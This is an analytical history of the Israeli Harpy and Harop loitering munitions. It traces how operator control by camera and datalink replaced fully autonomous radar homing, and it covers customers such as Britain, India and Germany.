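# The Harop's operator-controlled camera mode and the move away from full autonomy

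## The Harpy, the Harop and the operator's part in an attack

The Harop is an Israeli loitering munition, an expendable armed aircraft that circles over an area until a target appears, then dives into it and explodes. Its manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), derived it from an older loitering munition, the Harpy. The two differ mainly in how their targets are chosen. A Harpy attacks any radar in its area whose signal matches an entry in its memory, and nobody takes part in the decision after launch. A Harop carries a camera and a radio link, and an operator on the ground watches the camera image and chooses what to hit.

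The two weapons are similar in most other respects. The Aviationist's *Let’s Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions* (2022), an article written with IAI's help, says they share a wing shape, launch canisters, a ground control shelter and nearly all their training and logistics. IAI still sells the Harpy alongside the Harop, and its sales brochures for both are dated October 2025. *HARPY* (2025) describes the older weapon as "fully autonomous and independent" and lists enemy radars as its targets. *HAROP* (2025) offers a "man-in-the-loop attack" on tanks, command posts, supply depots, unmanned vessels and air defence systems.

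### A weapon aimed at an area

The crew of an ordinary guided missile needs a target, such as a radar or a bridge, before launch. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, write that loitering munitions differ because the crew sends them to a target area rather than a predefined target. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, add that the people who launch one need not know exactly when or where it will strike. Naval News' *Loitering Munitions*, a sponsored text about IAI's products, uses the slogan "shoot first and then seek a target".

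Some missiles also search for their targets, but only briefly and within a small area, while a Harop can search for hours. FlightGlobal's *IAI's Harop ups the stakes on SEAD*, written while the weapon was still in development, gave its endurance as six hours, and IAI now gives nine.

A loitering munition also differs from an armed drone, which releases its weapons and flies home. The Harpy and the Harop carry their warheads inside the body and cannot land. According to The Aviationist, IAI left out landing gear and parachutes because they would have added cost, complexity and weight; only some test prototypes had a simple undercarriage, so that engineers could recover and study them.

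The question of the operator's role arises because a loitering munition attacks long after it is launched. A crew that fires a missile at known coordinates has already chosen the target, while a crew that launches a loitering munition has chosen only a region and a period of a few hours. Either a person selects the target over a radio link while the weapon is in the air, or a computer on board does.

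### How a Harpy attacks

IAI built the Harpy for the suppression of enemy air defences (SEAD), which means destroying air-defence radars and missiles or preventing their use. Boulanin and Verbruggen trace the idea to the 1982 war in Lebanon, where Israel used decoy drones and radar-homing missiles against air defences with great success.

The crew programs the Harpy on the ground and launches it from a canister with a rocket booster. It flies to a preset area and circles there while its receiver searches for radar signals. The onboard computer compares each signal with a library of known air-defence radars, and when it finds a match the Harpy dives on the transmitter. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the Harpy breaks off and goes back to circling.

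A Harpy therefore cannot attack anything that does not transmit, such as a missile launcher, a command post, a supply truck or a radar that its crew has switched off. It can still suppress a missile battery, because a radar that is off cannot guide missiles, and a Harpy overhead can keep a cautious crew from transmitting for hours. But the battery survives, and its crew can switch the radar on again once the Harpy has gone.

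### Seekers, targets and the datalink

A weapon's seeker steers it to its target. The Harpy has an anti-radiation seeker, a passive radio receiver that guides it towards a transmitting radar. The Harop has an electro-optical/infrared (EO/IR) seeker, a daylight and thermal camera. The operator uses the camera to find a target, and the weapon then tracks the target's image and hits it. Manufacturers accordingly sort targets into emitting and non-emitting ones. Non-emitting targets, such as vehicles, launchers and radars that are not transmitting, send out no radar signal. A camera can be used against both kinds, because a transmitting radar is also visible, but only if someone finds the target in the picture.

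Finding the target is the hard part, because a camera takes in only a small patch of ground at a time, whereas an anti-radiation seeker can pick up signals from a wide area at once. The sponsored text in Naval News compares searching by camera alone to looking "through a straw" in order to promote a smaller IAI weapon, the Mini Harpy, whose radar receiver can point its camera at a suspected target. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) presents it as the only loitering munition with both types of seeker, which is hard to reconcile with the many accounts in which the Harop also kept the Harpy's radar homing.

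A weapon with a camera in its nose also needs a datalink before anyone on the ground can influence its attack. This radio connection carries video and status to the operator and commands back to the munition. The Aviationist gives the Harop's two-way link a range of about 200 km, while FlightGlobal described a satellite link through which the operator could select targets for as long as the weapon stayed in the air.

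A designer could in principle use the camera without an operator by adding automatic target recognition, which is software that classifies objects in sensor data as targets. The Harpy does something comparable with radio signals, but matching a signal against a library is much simpler than picking a target out of a landscape. Boulanin and Verbruggen surveyed recognition software in 2017 and found that it worked best on large, distinctive objects, and that its performance fell quickly in cluttered surroundings and bad weather. Bode and Watts add that whether a person is a lawful target depends on context as well as appearance, a difficulty that better image processing would not remove. The limits of recognition software were therefore an engineering reason to put an operator behind the Harop's camera, apart from any legal or moral reason.

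### Autonomous flight and autonomous attack

IAI's Harop brochure lists both "Autonomous platform operation" and "Man-in-the-loop attack". The two are compatible because "autonomous" here refers to flying. After launch, a Harop flies itself to the loitering area while the operator periodically checks its position and status. With several in the air, the operator can take over one for a search while the others circle by themselves. Even then, the operator doesn't steer it with a joystick. Bode and Watts quote an executive of AeroVironment, an American manufacturer, as saying that with his company's munitions, the operator indicates what the camera should look at and the onboard computer flies the aircraft there.

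Once the operator has marked a target, the Harop also tracks it and dives on it without manual steering. All of this is automation, some of it quite demanding, but the operator decides which vehicle on the road is the target.

For this reason Boulanin and Verbruggen consider it imprecise, "if not meaningless", to call a whole weapon autonomous, and ask instead which functions it performs on its own. They observe that few people worry about autonomous navigation but many worry about autonomous targeting. A Harpy does both autonomously. A Harop under its operator's control navigates autonomously, but a person chooses the target.

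IAI uses "autonomous" for both flight and attack. On its Harpy page, IAI uses "Fully Autonomous" for a weapon that selects its own targets. It offers the Mini Harpy with "Man in the loop (MITL) or Fully Autonomous operation as an option", where the phrase must also cover the attack. In the Harop brochure, "autonomous" covers only the flight, but the brochure's descriptive paragraphs are less clear. In them, the Harop itself locates and identifies targets, plans a route and pursues the strike, while a remote control post supervises and can abort "if required". Someone who read only those paragraphs could fairly conclude that the weapon attacks unless a person stops it. According to a more specific account in The Aviationist, the operator selects a target in the video and initiates the attack. That account agrees with the brochure's "man-in-the-loop" entry and is the better guide, although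 IAI published both the entry and the descriptive paragraphs. Some of the disagreement in the literature over how autonomous the Harop is may come from such wording.

### In the loop, on the loop and full autonomy

The "loop" in these phrases is the cycle of finding a target, deciding on it and attacking it. In a 2012 report, Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group that campaigns against autonomous weapons, sorted weapons by the human's place in that cycle. An example shows how the arrangements differ. A munition is circling above a truck-mounted air-defence radar that has been transmitting. The radar's crew switches it off and drives away.

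With an operator in the loop (many sources write "man in the loop"), a person must choose or approve each target before the weapon attacks. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes the Human Rights Watch version, under which such weapons deliver force "only with a human command". An operator with a camera can keep a radar truck in view after its radar goes silent, follow it down the road and order an attack, but the truck gets away if the operator gives no order. If the truck stops beside a block of flats during the dive, the operator can abort the attack and return the munition to loitering.

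A weapon with an operator on the loop can attack by itself, but the operator watches it and can stop it. To attack the silent truck this way, a munition would need a camera and recognition software to classify the truck as a target and begin its dive. If the operator is distracted or unsure and does not override it, the munition hits the truck. If a weapon needs an order to attack, the same inaction prevents the strike, and so does a broken datalink. A weapon that needs no order can continue its attack without the link, unless its designers have made it stop. Human Rights Watch therefore counts a weapon as fully autonomous, even with a person on the loop, if the supervision is so limited that it makes no practical difference.

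For the Harpy, full autonomy means that the weapon selects and attacks targets after launch with no further human decision. If a Harpy dives at a radar truck and loses its signal, it climbs back to its circuit, and the truck can drive off unobserved. If the truck parks elsewhere in the area and starts transmitting again, the Harpy can attack it there without anyone having checked what is next to it. The Harpy can break off an attack when the signal stops, but not when the attack has become a bad idea for some other reason.

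The Harpy can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", which is how the Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* says only that the Harpy "arguably" meets the American definition. In 2012 an advisory board to the US Department of Defense denied that fully autonomous weapons exist, on the ground that humans supervise every system to some degree. With the Harpy, people set the area, the loitering time and the types of radar in advance, but the launch crew never picks out the particular radar and may not know that it exists. Bode and Watts found no way to verify from open sources when crews operate the Harpy or the Harop autonomously and when manually.

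No single authority defines these terms, and the same arrangement can have different labels. The American terms come from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a policy directive that uses the terms "semi-autonomous" and "autonomous" rather than "loop" terms such as "human in the loop".

| What happens before an attack | Human Rights Watch | Bode and Watts | U.S. Department of Defense |
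|---|---|---|---|
| A person picks the target from the video | In the loop | In the loop | Semi-autonomous |
| Software finds a target and a person approves it | In the loop | On the loop | Semi-autonomous |
| The weapon attacks unless a person stops it | On the loop | On the loop | Autonomous, operator-supervised |
| The weapon attacks with no human involvement | Out of the loop | Out of the loop | Autonomous |

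The main disagreement is over the second row, where a person approves a target the system has found. Bode and Watts place that person only on the loop, although manufacturers advertise many such munitions as having a human in it. Just Security uses "in" the loop more broadly, applying it to an American drone that identifies a potential target and then waits for the operator's decision. The broader usage is more practical, since in both of the first two rows no attack happens without a person's consent. But it hides how much more judgement it takes to search a road for a truck than to agree that the box on the screen contains one.

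The American directive on autonomous weapons does not require a human in the loop, although officials and analysts often say it does, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and it classes a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous. By that standard, a Harop that relied entirely on a camera and an operator would be semi-autonomous. If it could also home on radars by itself, it would be autonomous, even if operators rarely used that mode.

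It matters what IAI added to the Harpy (the camera, the datalink and the power to abort), in what order, and what it kept besides the airframe and the autonomous flight. It also matters who wanted the change. An air force that could not hit silent radars and launchers would have asked for a camera, and the operator might have been added only because software could not yet interpret the images. A buyer or government uneasy about a weapon that picks its own targets would have asked for the operator first.

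## 1999 to 2004: the first plans to give the Harpy a camera and a datalink

IAI unveiled the Harop in 2009 but began developing it in the late 1990s, according to a press account cited in Watts and Bode's *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (2023). Two projects from around that time look like forerunners of the Harop: Cutlass, a joint proposal with the American company Raytheon, and a Harpy with a datalink and a second sensor.

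### Cutlass

Cutlass, short for "Combat Uninhabited Target Locate and Strike System", made its debut at the Paris Air Show in 1999, according to Defense Update's *Israel Unveils “Harop” Loitering Anti-Missile Drone*. That article, the main account of Cutlass, appeared a decade later, when IAI was promoting the Harop in India. It describes Cutlass as a combination of the Harpy's airframe and "advanced sensors" from Raytheon, which also made HARM, the radar-homing missile carried by American combat aircraft. IAI and Raytheon intended Cutlass to be launched from ships to support US Navy operations over land.

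Cutlass was to fly at 100 knots (185 km/h) for six hours, with a maximum range of 1,000 km. Its search time would depend on the distance to the target area. Flying 1,000 km would take nearly five and a half hours and leave about half an hour to search, while flying 150 km would take fifty minutes and leave five hours.

The datalink also reached 150 km, but it needed a clear line of sight between the two antennas, which the curve of the earth blocks over long distances. By the usual formula for the radio horizon, a ship with an antenna 20 m above the water can reach a munition 150 km away only if the munition is at least about 1,000 m up. Cutlass was to get round this with a relay in every munition, so that one could pass signals to another farther out. The relays would also have helped during the attack. A munition diving at the edge of the link's range soon drops below the ship's horizon,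 but a second one circling overhead still has a line of sight to both the ship and the first munition.

Defense Update contrasts Cutlass with "the autonomous Harpy" because of this link, which suggests that people on the ship would have had some part in the attack. It does not specify what they would have done or what the "advanced sensors" were. A camera is most likely, given what came later, but this is a guess.

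One source suggests that Americans wanted a Harpy with a camera at that time. Cole (1999), in *Peace Time*, a short note on the military affairs website StrategyPage, wrote that the United States had hoped to use the Harpy for reconnaissance in the Kosovo war that spring. A reconnaissance Harpy would have needed both a camera and a link to send back the pictures. Cole gives no source, so this is weak evidence. He names the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as one obstacle. The treaty banned ground-launched cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, and the Harpy, with a 32 kg warhead and a range that Cole puts at 600 km, might have counted as one. The treaty did not cover missiles launched from ships, so Cutlass would have been exempt, though there is no evidence that IAI and Raytheon chose ships for that reason.

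Defense Update describes the Harop's ancestry as a series of international partnerships that "never fully matured", and Cutlass was the earliest of them.

### A datalink for sharing out targets

Flight International, a trade magazine, described the other project in a brief news item. It reported that IAI was developing a Harpy with a datalink and a "dual electromagnetic/electro-optical sensor", meaning that the seeker would have a camera alongside the Harpy's radar receiver.

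The item is undated, but it almost certainly appeared in the last months of 2000 or soon after. It cites the magazine's 17–24 October issue for the news that Singapore had rejected another IAI missile. A Flight International story that seems to be the one cited mentions EADS, a European aerospace group formed in July 2000. An item on Indian drone purchases, with a slightly lower number in FlightGlobal's archive, describes deliveries in "early 2001" as still to come.

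Flight International reported that the datalink would let ground forces "allocate targets". A user could launch a whole "squadron" of Harpys into one area, where they would loiter as before but also receive continuous updates on potential targets. They would attack these in an order of priority set by a ground station or an aircraft. This purpose differed from the link's role in the later Harop, where an operator could look through the camera and approve or refuse each attack.

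This would have kept Harpys launched together from attacking some radars several times and missing others. According to an earlier Flight International report, a typical battery had three launchers with 18 Harpys each, or 54 in total. No Harpy had information about which targets the others were attacking. Suppose that six Harpys are circling over six transmitting radars and each attacks one at random. The chance that none of them attacks a given radar is (5/6)⁶, or about one in three, so on average two of the six radars survive while others take two or three hits. Real Harpys would not choose quite at random, but they could easily do worse, for example by all diving on the first radar to switch on. A ground station could avoid this waste by assigning each munition its own target. It could also send munitions against the radar that guides the missiles before less important ones.

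The planned link was therefore for coordination. Flight International's phrase "allocate targets" leaves unclear whether it would also have put an operator in the loop. The phrase could mean that someone on the ground would assign a particular radar or vehicle to each munition, which would attack nothing else. In that case, a person would have chosen every target. It could also mean that the ground station would only send out a ranked list, from which each Harpy would pick whatever it found. The weapon would then have been as autonomous as before, but with more recent instructions. The item doesn't mention sending video to an operator or calling off an attack, though it doesn't rule out either.

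The camera could also have worked without a human viewer. In a dual seeker, the radar receiver can bring the munition close to its target and the camera can take over for the final approach, so the dive continues even if the target's radar goes silent. That would fix one of the Harpy's main weaknesses. Flight International's later article on the Harop, *Israel special*, describes the camera as "enabling the operator to select targets" while the munition loiters. Between the two reports, the operator's role had changed from allocating targets to finding them.

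### What a radar-homing weapon misses

The military argument for a camera starts with the Harpy's inability to attack targets that aren't emitting. Defense Update names several kinds, including radars that their crews have shut down. An air force that plans to fly over the same area again would rather destroy such a radar than merely keep it quiet. Flight International had earlier reported that the existing Harpy could attack targets "that have switched off the emitter". According to IAI, the Harpy breaks off its attack instead, so the magazine may have meant only that the Harpy can wait until the radar comes back on.

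Mobile ballistic-missile launchers make a stronger case, because they don't need a radar, so an anti-radiation seeker has no signal to follow. The launcher is a large truck that spends most of its time under a bridge or in a shed, then comes out, raises its missile, fires and drives off. An aircraft that sets out when the launcher appears will usually arrive too late. A munition already circling nearby could reach it in minutes, if something on board can see it. Defense Update calls the Harop an "anti-missile drone" in its headline and presents it largely as a weapon for this purpose. The article describes the munition waiting over a suspected missile site until the silos or shelters open for firing.

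Israel had good reason to care about such launchers. Iraq fired about forty ballistic missiles at it in 1991, and coalition aircraft hunting for the launchers in the Iraqi desert had very little success.

Vehicles on the move are the remaining group, and they include mobile radars that have stopped transmitting and driven off.

These tactics are sound, and they explain why a user would want an imaging sensor. They also explain the datalink, since another aircraft may well be the one to report a launcher leaving its shed. They do not yet explain why a person should choose the target.

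### Why the camera called for an operator

The reason is that software can recognise a radar signal much more easily than a picture. A few measurements describe the signal, such as its frequency and the length and spacing of its pulses. A missile launcher's appearance changes with the angle, distance, light, season and anything its crew has covered it with, and from above it may look much like a timber lorry.

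Misidentification becomes a bigger problem the longer a munition searches. For example, a munition searching 100 square kilometres with a camera that sees a patch 200 m across needs 2,500 views to cover the area once. If its software mistakes something harmless for a launcher in one view out of a thousand, it will report two or three false launchers on every pass. These numbers are invented, but the proportions are plausible. An operator can dismiss a false alarm in a few seconds, whereas a munition acting on its own would dive on whatever it had misidentified, such as a timber lorry.

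Following a target that someone has already pointed out is far easier than finding one, and weapons had been doing it for decades. With early versions of the Maverick, an American missile of the 1970s, the pilot picked out a tank on a small television screen and locked the seeker onto it, and the missile then steered toward that part of the image. A camera-equipped Harpy could work the same way, but it would need a radio link that can carry video.

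In *UAVs*, a survey for a NATO course, van Blyenburgh (1999), the head of a European drone association, reported that imaging equipment was also becoming "ever smaller and more powerful". Van Blyenburgh noted a trend towards giving existing aircraft new roles by changing what they carried, but warned that this "sounds easier than it is". Cutlass followed this trend by putting new sensors on an old airframe.

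But the same survey shows that not everyone thought an operator was necessary. Germany had recently awarded one of Europe's largest drone development contracts for Taifun, an attack drone with a radar seeker and "automatic onboard target recognition". Taifun was meant to attack radar sites as well as vehicles and strategic structures, much the same non-emitting targets as the later Harop's, but software would recognise them. The United States was developing a similar weapon, LOCAAS, a small munition with a laser seeker, which it later cancelled.

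In 1999, a designer who wanted to hit silent targets could use either recognition software or a human operator. Taifun's makers chose recognition software and a radar seeker, which supplies its own illumination and copes with darkness and cloud better than a camera does. A development contract shows that a government thought the idea worth funding, but not that the software worked. As late as 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen found such software unreliable in cluttered surroundings. With an operator, IAI could avoid the hardest part of the problem and use existing technology. This is probably the best explanation for why the design included an operator, but it is an inference from the state of the technology. No IAI engineer is on record from these years as giving that reason.

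### Who asked for it

Most of the evidence for demand comes from sellers, and a need can exist without any customer having asked a manufacturer to meet it. Defense Update's list of targets describes a product that IAI was trying to sell to India and Turkey in 2009. The list is good evidence of how IAI promoted the Harop by then, but weaker evidence of why anyone began work on it ten years earlier.

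The closest thing to a buyer's request comes from South Korea, whose army had bought 100 Harpys in 1997 for about $50 million. In its earlier report, probably from 1999 or 2000, Flight International wrote that Seoul was negotiating for around 100 more, which "could include" versions with improved sensors for attacking targets that do not radiate. That wording leaves open whether the South Koreans had asked for the new sensors or IAI had offered them. The report does not mention a datalink or an operator.

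Defense Update reports that the companies adapted Cutlass for the US Navy's use, but not that the Navy had ordered or requested it. Interest from the Navy itself would be stronger evidence. IAI had long been courting the Pentagon. JTA's *IAI Urging U.S. Air Force to Test Radar Tracking Drone*, a news agency report apparently from the 1980s, describes an Israeli effort to have the original Harpy tested at an American air base. Israel Military Industries was also looking for an American partner, and in 1999 it agreed with Lockheed Martin to market Light Defender, another loitering weapon, in the United States. Flight International reported that Lockheed Martin later dropped the deal. An American partner with its own sensors was a way into the world's largest arms market, and that alone could explain much of Cutlass.

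The Kosovo war came too late to explain Cutlass. NATO stopped bombing on 10 June 1999 and the Paris Air Show opened a few days later, so IAI and Raytheon must have started on the idea before anyone could have drawn lessons from the war. The war could have encouraged the datalink-equipped Harpy of 2000, though no source makes the connection. Serbian missile crews kept their radars off for much of the campaign, and many of their mobile batteries survived it. Bolkcom (2001), in *Airborne Electronic Warfare*, a report for the US Congress, counts the campaign among the reasons to reassess electronic warfare. But Van Blyenburgh, speaking three months after the war, expected demand to grow for autonomous radar-homing drones, and named the Harpy as an example.

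No published requirement from Israel's own armed forces has turned up for either project. They already operated the Harpy, remembered 1991, and seldom publish what they ask of their manufacturers. An unpublished request is therefore quite possible, and the case for Israeli military demand rests on that plausibility.

No legal or moral unease about the Harpy's autonomy appears in these accounts. The only legal problem, raised in Cole's note, concerns the weapon's range and would have applied equally with an operator in charge. The omission proves little about what officials said in private, since these are a handful of short trade reports, but the stated reasons for the new equipment are reaching more targets and wasting fewer munitions.

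The autonomous Harpy meanwhile stayed in production. China, which had bought some in 1994, signed a contract with IAI in 2003 to upgrade them, and the United States demanded that Israel cancel the work. FlightGlobal's January 2005 report on the dispute described the Harpy then in production as still homing on emissions.

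## 2005 to 2026: what buyers asked for and what they bought

Several governments have bought or tested the Harop, but a sale doesn't show that the buyer influenced its design. IAI was already planning a Harpy with a camera and a datalink by about 2000. A later customer could have led IAI to add an operator only by asking for one before IAI offered it, though it could also have paid IAI to change the operator's role afterwards. Governments rarely publish what they want from a munition, and most reports of Harop sales are based on IAI's own announcements. The fullest records come from Britain and Germany, neither of which took the Harop into service.

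| Customer | Known requirement | Outcome | Operator control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, 2005 or later | None published | Acquired the Harop; date disputed | Offered |
| Britain, 2005–2018 | Precise attacks on briefly visible targets | Turned down the Harop, then cancelled its own weapon | Wanted, by the manufacturer's account |
| India, 2009 | None published | Bought the Harop | Offered |
| Germany, 2009–2016 | Precise attacks from a distance, with a reconnaissance drone | Paid for changes and trials, then did not buy | Offered, then adapted for Germany |
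| Two Asian customers, 2021 | None published | Bought naval and land versions | Offered |
| United States, 2026 | Range above 100 km against air defences | American licensee planned to compete | Offered, beside the autonomous Harpy |

### Turkey and India

Turkey, which already had the Harpy, is often named as the Harop's first customer, but its supposed 2005 order is doubtful. Defense Update's *IAI Gets $100 Million Contract for HAROP Killer Drones*, an article about the June 2009 Paris Air Show, repeats a belief that Turkey was the launch customer in 2005. Only months earlier, Defense Update had reported that the Turkish defence ministry was still considering the weapon at the end of 2008 and that IAI was negotiating a possible sale. If Turkey had ordered Harops in 2005, it might have been negotiating for more, but its ministry would hardly still have been deciding whether to add them to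 its Harpys.

Airforce Technology gives a price of $100 million for the Turkish sale, but that figure probably belongs to a different sale. Defense Update reports a 2009 contract worth over $100 million with an unnamed foreign customer, then mentions Turkey in the next sentence without giving a price. A later writer could easily have confused the two sales.

Turkey got the Harop at some point, according to Watts and Bode, who list it as a user of both the Harpy and the Harop. Defense Update reports that in 2008 the ministry was interested in the Harop as a way to enhance what its Harpys could do, which suggests it wanted to reach more targets. There is no sign that Turkey asked for operator control.

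India's purchase is better documented. IAI unveiled the Harop in India just before the Aero India show of February 2009, and Defense Update reported that India was considering it as part of a procurement programme worth over $1 billion. When IAI announced its contract with the unnamed customer in June, foreign sources hinted that the customer was India. Airforce Technology writes that the Indian air force bought ten Harops for $100 million in September. The prices match, so this was probably the same contract, with the buyer's name coming out some months after the announcement.

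"Ten Harops" could mean ten munitions or ten complete systems. Ten munitions for $100 million would have cost $10 million each, whereas South Korea paid about half a million dollars for each of its Harpys in 1997. Adding a camera and a datalink doesn't make an expendable aircraft twenty times more expensive. IAI also sells the weapon in larger units, which FlightGlobal describes as several munitions in transportable launchers and a control shelter. India therefore probably bought ten systems, which could have included a hundred or so munitions. The same ambiguity affects totals that include later orders, since The Jerusalem Post's *Israel Aerospace Industries, Palladyne AI to team up to sell Harpy, Harop* links to a report that India planned to buy 15 Harop drones.

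No Indian requirement is public either. IAI was still developing the Harop in early 2009, so an early customer could have influenced details. But the Harop already had its camera when IAI unveiled it in India, and by June IAI was advertising that an operator could order an attack, call it off and inspect the damage through a second Harop's camera. The Indian air force may have valued these features highly, but IAI was offering them to everyone at the Paris show.

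### White Hawk and the British competition

Britain's Ministry of Defence began a Loitering Munition Capability Demonstration in 2005, as part of a programme to give the army's artillery more precise weapons. In October, a team led by the European missile maker MBDA, with IAI as a partner, presented a version of the Harop called White Hawk. IAI had just clashed with the US government over its dealings with China involving the Harpy, so a NATO government would have been an especially welcome customer.

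FlightGlobal's *Rivals unveil concepts for loitering munition demo* describes a contest between variants of the Harpy and the Sparrow, another Israeli drone. Think Defence's *Fire Shadow Loitering Munition*, a history of the British programme, adds a third entry, TARES, from Thales and the German company Rheinmetall. TARES was a variant of Taifun, a German attack drone whose makers had wanted software to recognise its targets. Think Defence gives TARES a range of 200 km and a loiter time of four hours, but does not explain who or what would have picked the targets. There is no record of the British rejecting TARES because it chose its own targets, which would have been good evidence of a customer demanding an operator.

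White Hawk reached the final round but, according to Defense Update, lost because the ministry insisted on an "all British" team. The timing supports this. At the end of 2005 the government published a Defence Industrial Strategy, which concluded that Britain had too much capacity to make complex weapons and called for partnership with industry to keep the essential skills in the country. At the Farnborough air show in 2006 Lord Drayson, the minister responsible, announced that the loitering munition would go to a single supplier, a British industrial team under MBDA, provided that the army still needed it and the price was right. MBDA recounted these decisions in an announcement that appears in DefenceTalk's *Fire Shadow Weapon System to Meet the UK MoD Loitering Munition Requirement* (2007).

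The team was British in a broad sense. It included Thales UK and a British subsidiary of Lockheed Martin, and MBDA itself had led the White Hawk bid. The ministry objected to buying an Israeli design when it could pay for work in Britain. There is no record that it complained about the Harop's performance or about how much the operator could control.

### What Britain wanted from Fire Shadow

The replacement was called Fire Shadow, and MBDA's account of it explains most explicitly why a customer would want an operator. MBDA wrote that enemies in recent fighting had shown themselves only fleetingly, so the army needed a cheap munition that could wait over the battlefield for hours, strike quickly and still comply with "increasingly demanding rules of engagement". Rules of engagement are orders on when, where and against whom soldiers may use force.

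Fire Shadow was to receive information about possible targets from surveillance aircraft, the army's planned Watchkeeper drone or a soldier on the ground. MBDA's *Fire Shadow Weapon System* (2011), a data sheet, lists a two-way datalink, the ability to change targets in flight and an onboard sensor that sends day and night images. A munition could fly straight to a target or circle first. In either case, an operator decided on the attack and stayed in control during the dive. The operator could steer the weapon away if non-combatants appeared near the target at the last moment. MBDA said it included this feature "to meet complex rules of engagement".

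A commander working under strict rules would need a person watching even if the recognition software were perfect, because people can walk into the target area after the munition has correctly identified a truck. Someone has to notice them and decide whether the attack may go on. This reason for operator control is separate from the engineering one, which was that software couldn't reliably find a truck in a camera image.

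The statement is imperfect evidence of customer demand because it came from MBDA, not the ministry. MBDA explicitly attributed two figures to the British requirement, a range above 150 km and an accuracy of better than one metre. It linked the operator to rules of engagement in a separate sentence. The ministry may have required an operator, or MBDA may have concluded that the army could not use the weapon without one. Either way, MBDA was designing the weapon closely with a single customer and had little reason to invent a constraint that the customer did not have.

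FlightGlobal reported that the first flight, in Wales in April 2008, followed a pre-programmed course and ended in an attack manoeuvre. A flight at Vidsel in Sweden in November 2010 tested the datalink. An operator did not select and engage a representative target until May 2011, again at Vidsel, as FlightGlobal reported from the London arms fair that year.

By then the range had shrunk to about 100 km, and the loitering time had fallen from about ten hours to six. The ministry planned to have 25 munitions by March 2012 as a first capability for Afghanistan. It demonstrated them in June 2012, but they succeeded less often than it had hoped, and the official in charge decided the weapon was too immature to deploy. Think Defence mentions further delays in 2013, reportedly over how the army would use the weapon. The army kept testing it for a time, but the ministry formally cancelled the project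 in 2018 and wrote off £95.5 million.

British wishes could have influenced the Harop through White Hawk. IAI and MBDA were preparing their bid for the same ministry, so they must have known something of what it wanted, and IAI could have strengthened the operator's role in response. But plans for the camera and datalink were already at least five years old in 2005. No published account lists changes that IAI made for White Hawk, and Hambling, in *Frontline Tech*, calls it simply a modified Harop. The British case is good evidence that a customer of the time wanted an operator, but evidence that Britain is the reason the Harop has one would have to come from IAI's or MBDA's files.

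### Germany pays for changes

Germany went further than Britain by paying IAI to alter the Harop. The Israeli and German defence ministries had earlier agreed that IAI and Rheinmetall would develop loitering weapons together. Defense Update's *Israel, Germany Sign Cooperation Agreement for the Development of Loitering Weapons* is undated, but describes IAI as still working with MBDA on the British programme, which suggests 2005 or 2006. It describes IAI's contribution as a precision-attack derivative of the Harpy, "formerly known as Cuttlass". If that is right, the weapon Germany was considering came directly from the project that IAI and Raytheon had shown in 1999.

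The German project was WABEP, a German abbreviation for a weapon system to attack individual and point targets from a distance. It paired the Harop with the KZO, the German army's reconnaissance drone made by Rheinmetall. The KZO would find and identify a target while a Harop circled in the same airspace, ready to attack it. The Harop would therefore not have to search an area through its narrow camera view.

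In 2009 IAI signed a contract to supply the system to the German army. FlightGlobal reported that the German ministry had paid earlier that year to adapt the design "to meet its specific requirements". The ministry did not publish those requirements, but trials in 2011 give some idea of them. Rheinmetall's *Unmanned reconnaissance and target engagement combined* describes how the companies linked the ground stations of the reconnaissance system and the Harop so that they could exchange images and target data. The reconnaissance equipment found fixed and moving targets, and the shared computer passed their details to the Harop, which flew towards them. Staff at both stations had to verify the target before the final authorisation to attack. Rheinmetall wrote that this followed "future operational protocols", so the check was part of how the German forces meant to use the weapon.

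For these trials, Rheinmetall put the KZO's sensors and radio relay into a manned aircraft, a converted twin-engine Diamond DA42. Defense Update's *Israeli, German UAVs Network to Form an Integrated Reconnaissance and Strike Asset* mentions relays on both a KZO and the manned aircraft, but Rheinmetall's own account is the better source. So the companies demonstrated the network without having to fly the two drones together.

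Rheinmetall wrote that the system allowed an abort just before impact "when linked with the KZO", which served as the relay. A relay aircraft overhead can maintain the connection during the dive, as those planned for Cutlass would have done. WABEP applied this idea to a weapon that a customer was paying to adapt, and it let the operator call off an attack later than the Harop's own link might have allowed.

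According to members of the Bundestag, the German parliament, the government stated in 2009 that the person firing the weapon could watch the target until shortly before impact, adjust the aim and break off the attack if necessary. They quote this statement in a question reprinted in *Loitering Munition für die Bundeswehr*, the federal government's reply of February 2024. The government declined to confirm anything in the introduction to their question, but they give the number of the 2009 parliamentary paper, so the quotation is probably accurate.

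Germany is the customer most likely to have shaped the operator's role, but it came late, and its only known additions were a second ground station and a longer-lasting link. FlightGlobal's 2009 report describes a Harop whose operator could already abort an attack to prevent harm to people or property near the target. IAI had been promoting the same function at the Paris show that June.

Germany then did not buy the weapon. A planning list from January 2016 still included WABEP, but marked it "keine Beschaffung" ("no procurement"). That note is hard to reconcile with Airforce Technology's statement that Germany purchased an undisclosed number of Harops in 2009, though the contract may have covered only enough munitions for development and trials. Watts and Bode, who also mention the contract, conclude that the German military ultimately chose not to buy the system. Germany should therefore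 not be listed as a Harop user.

### Orders and offers since 2021

By the 2020s the Harop had seen combat, notably with Azerbaijan in 2016 and 2020. Watts and Bode also list Morocco as a user, citing press reports of a $22 million deal. In early 2021 IAI announced three contracts together worth over $100 million. FORCE's *IAI to Supply Loitering Munition Systems to Asian Countries* describes them as a naval Harop for one Asian navy, a land version for another Asian customer, and the Rotem, a small IAI munition that takes off vertically, for a third country. IAI did not name the buyers or give a price for each contract, so the announcement does not show how much of the total was for the Harop.

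IAI advertised the naval Harop as an alternative or a complement to anti-ship missiles. It sends pictures to the ship's control room, so a commander can gather intelligence, assess a target and attack without waiting for outside help. The sales pitch includes the operator much more for reconnaissance than for restraint, since a Harop with someone watching its camera is also a reconnaissance aircraft, and a small navy may have few of those.

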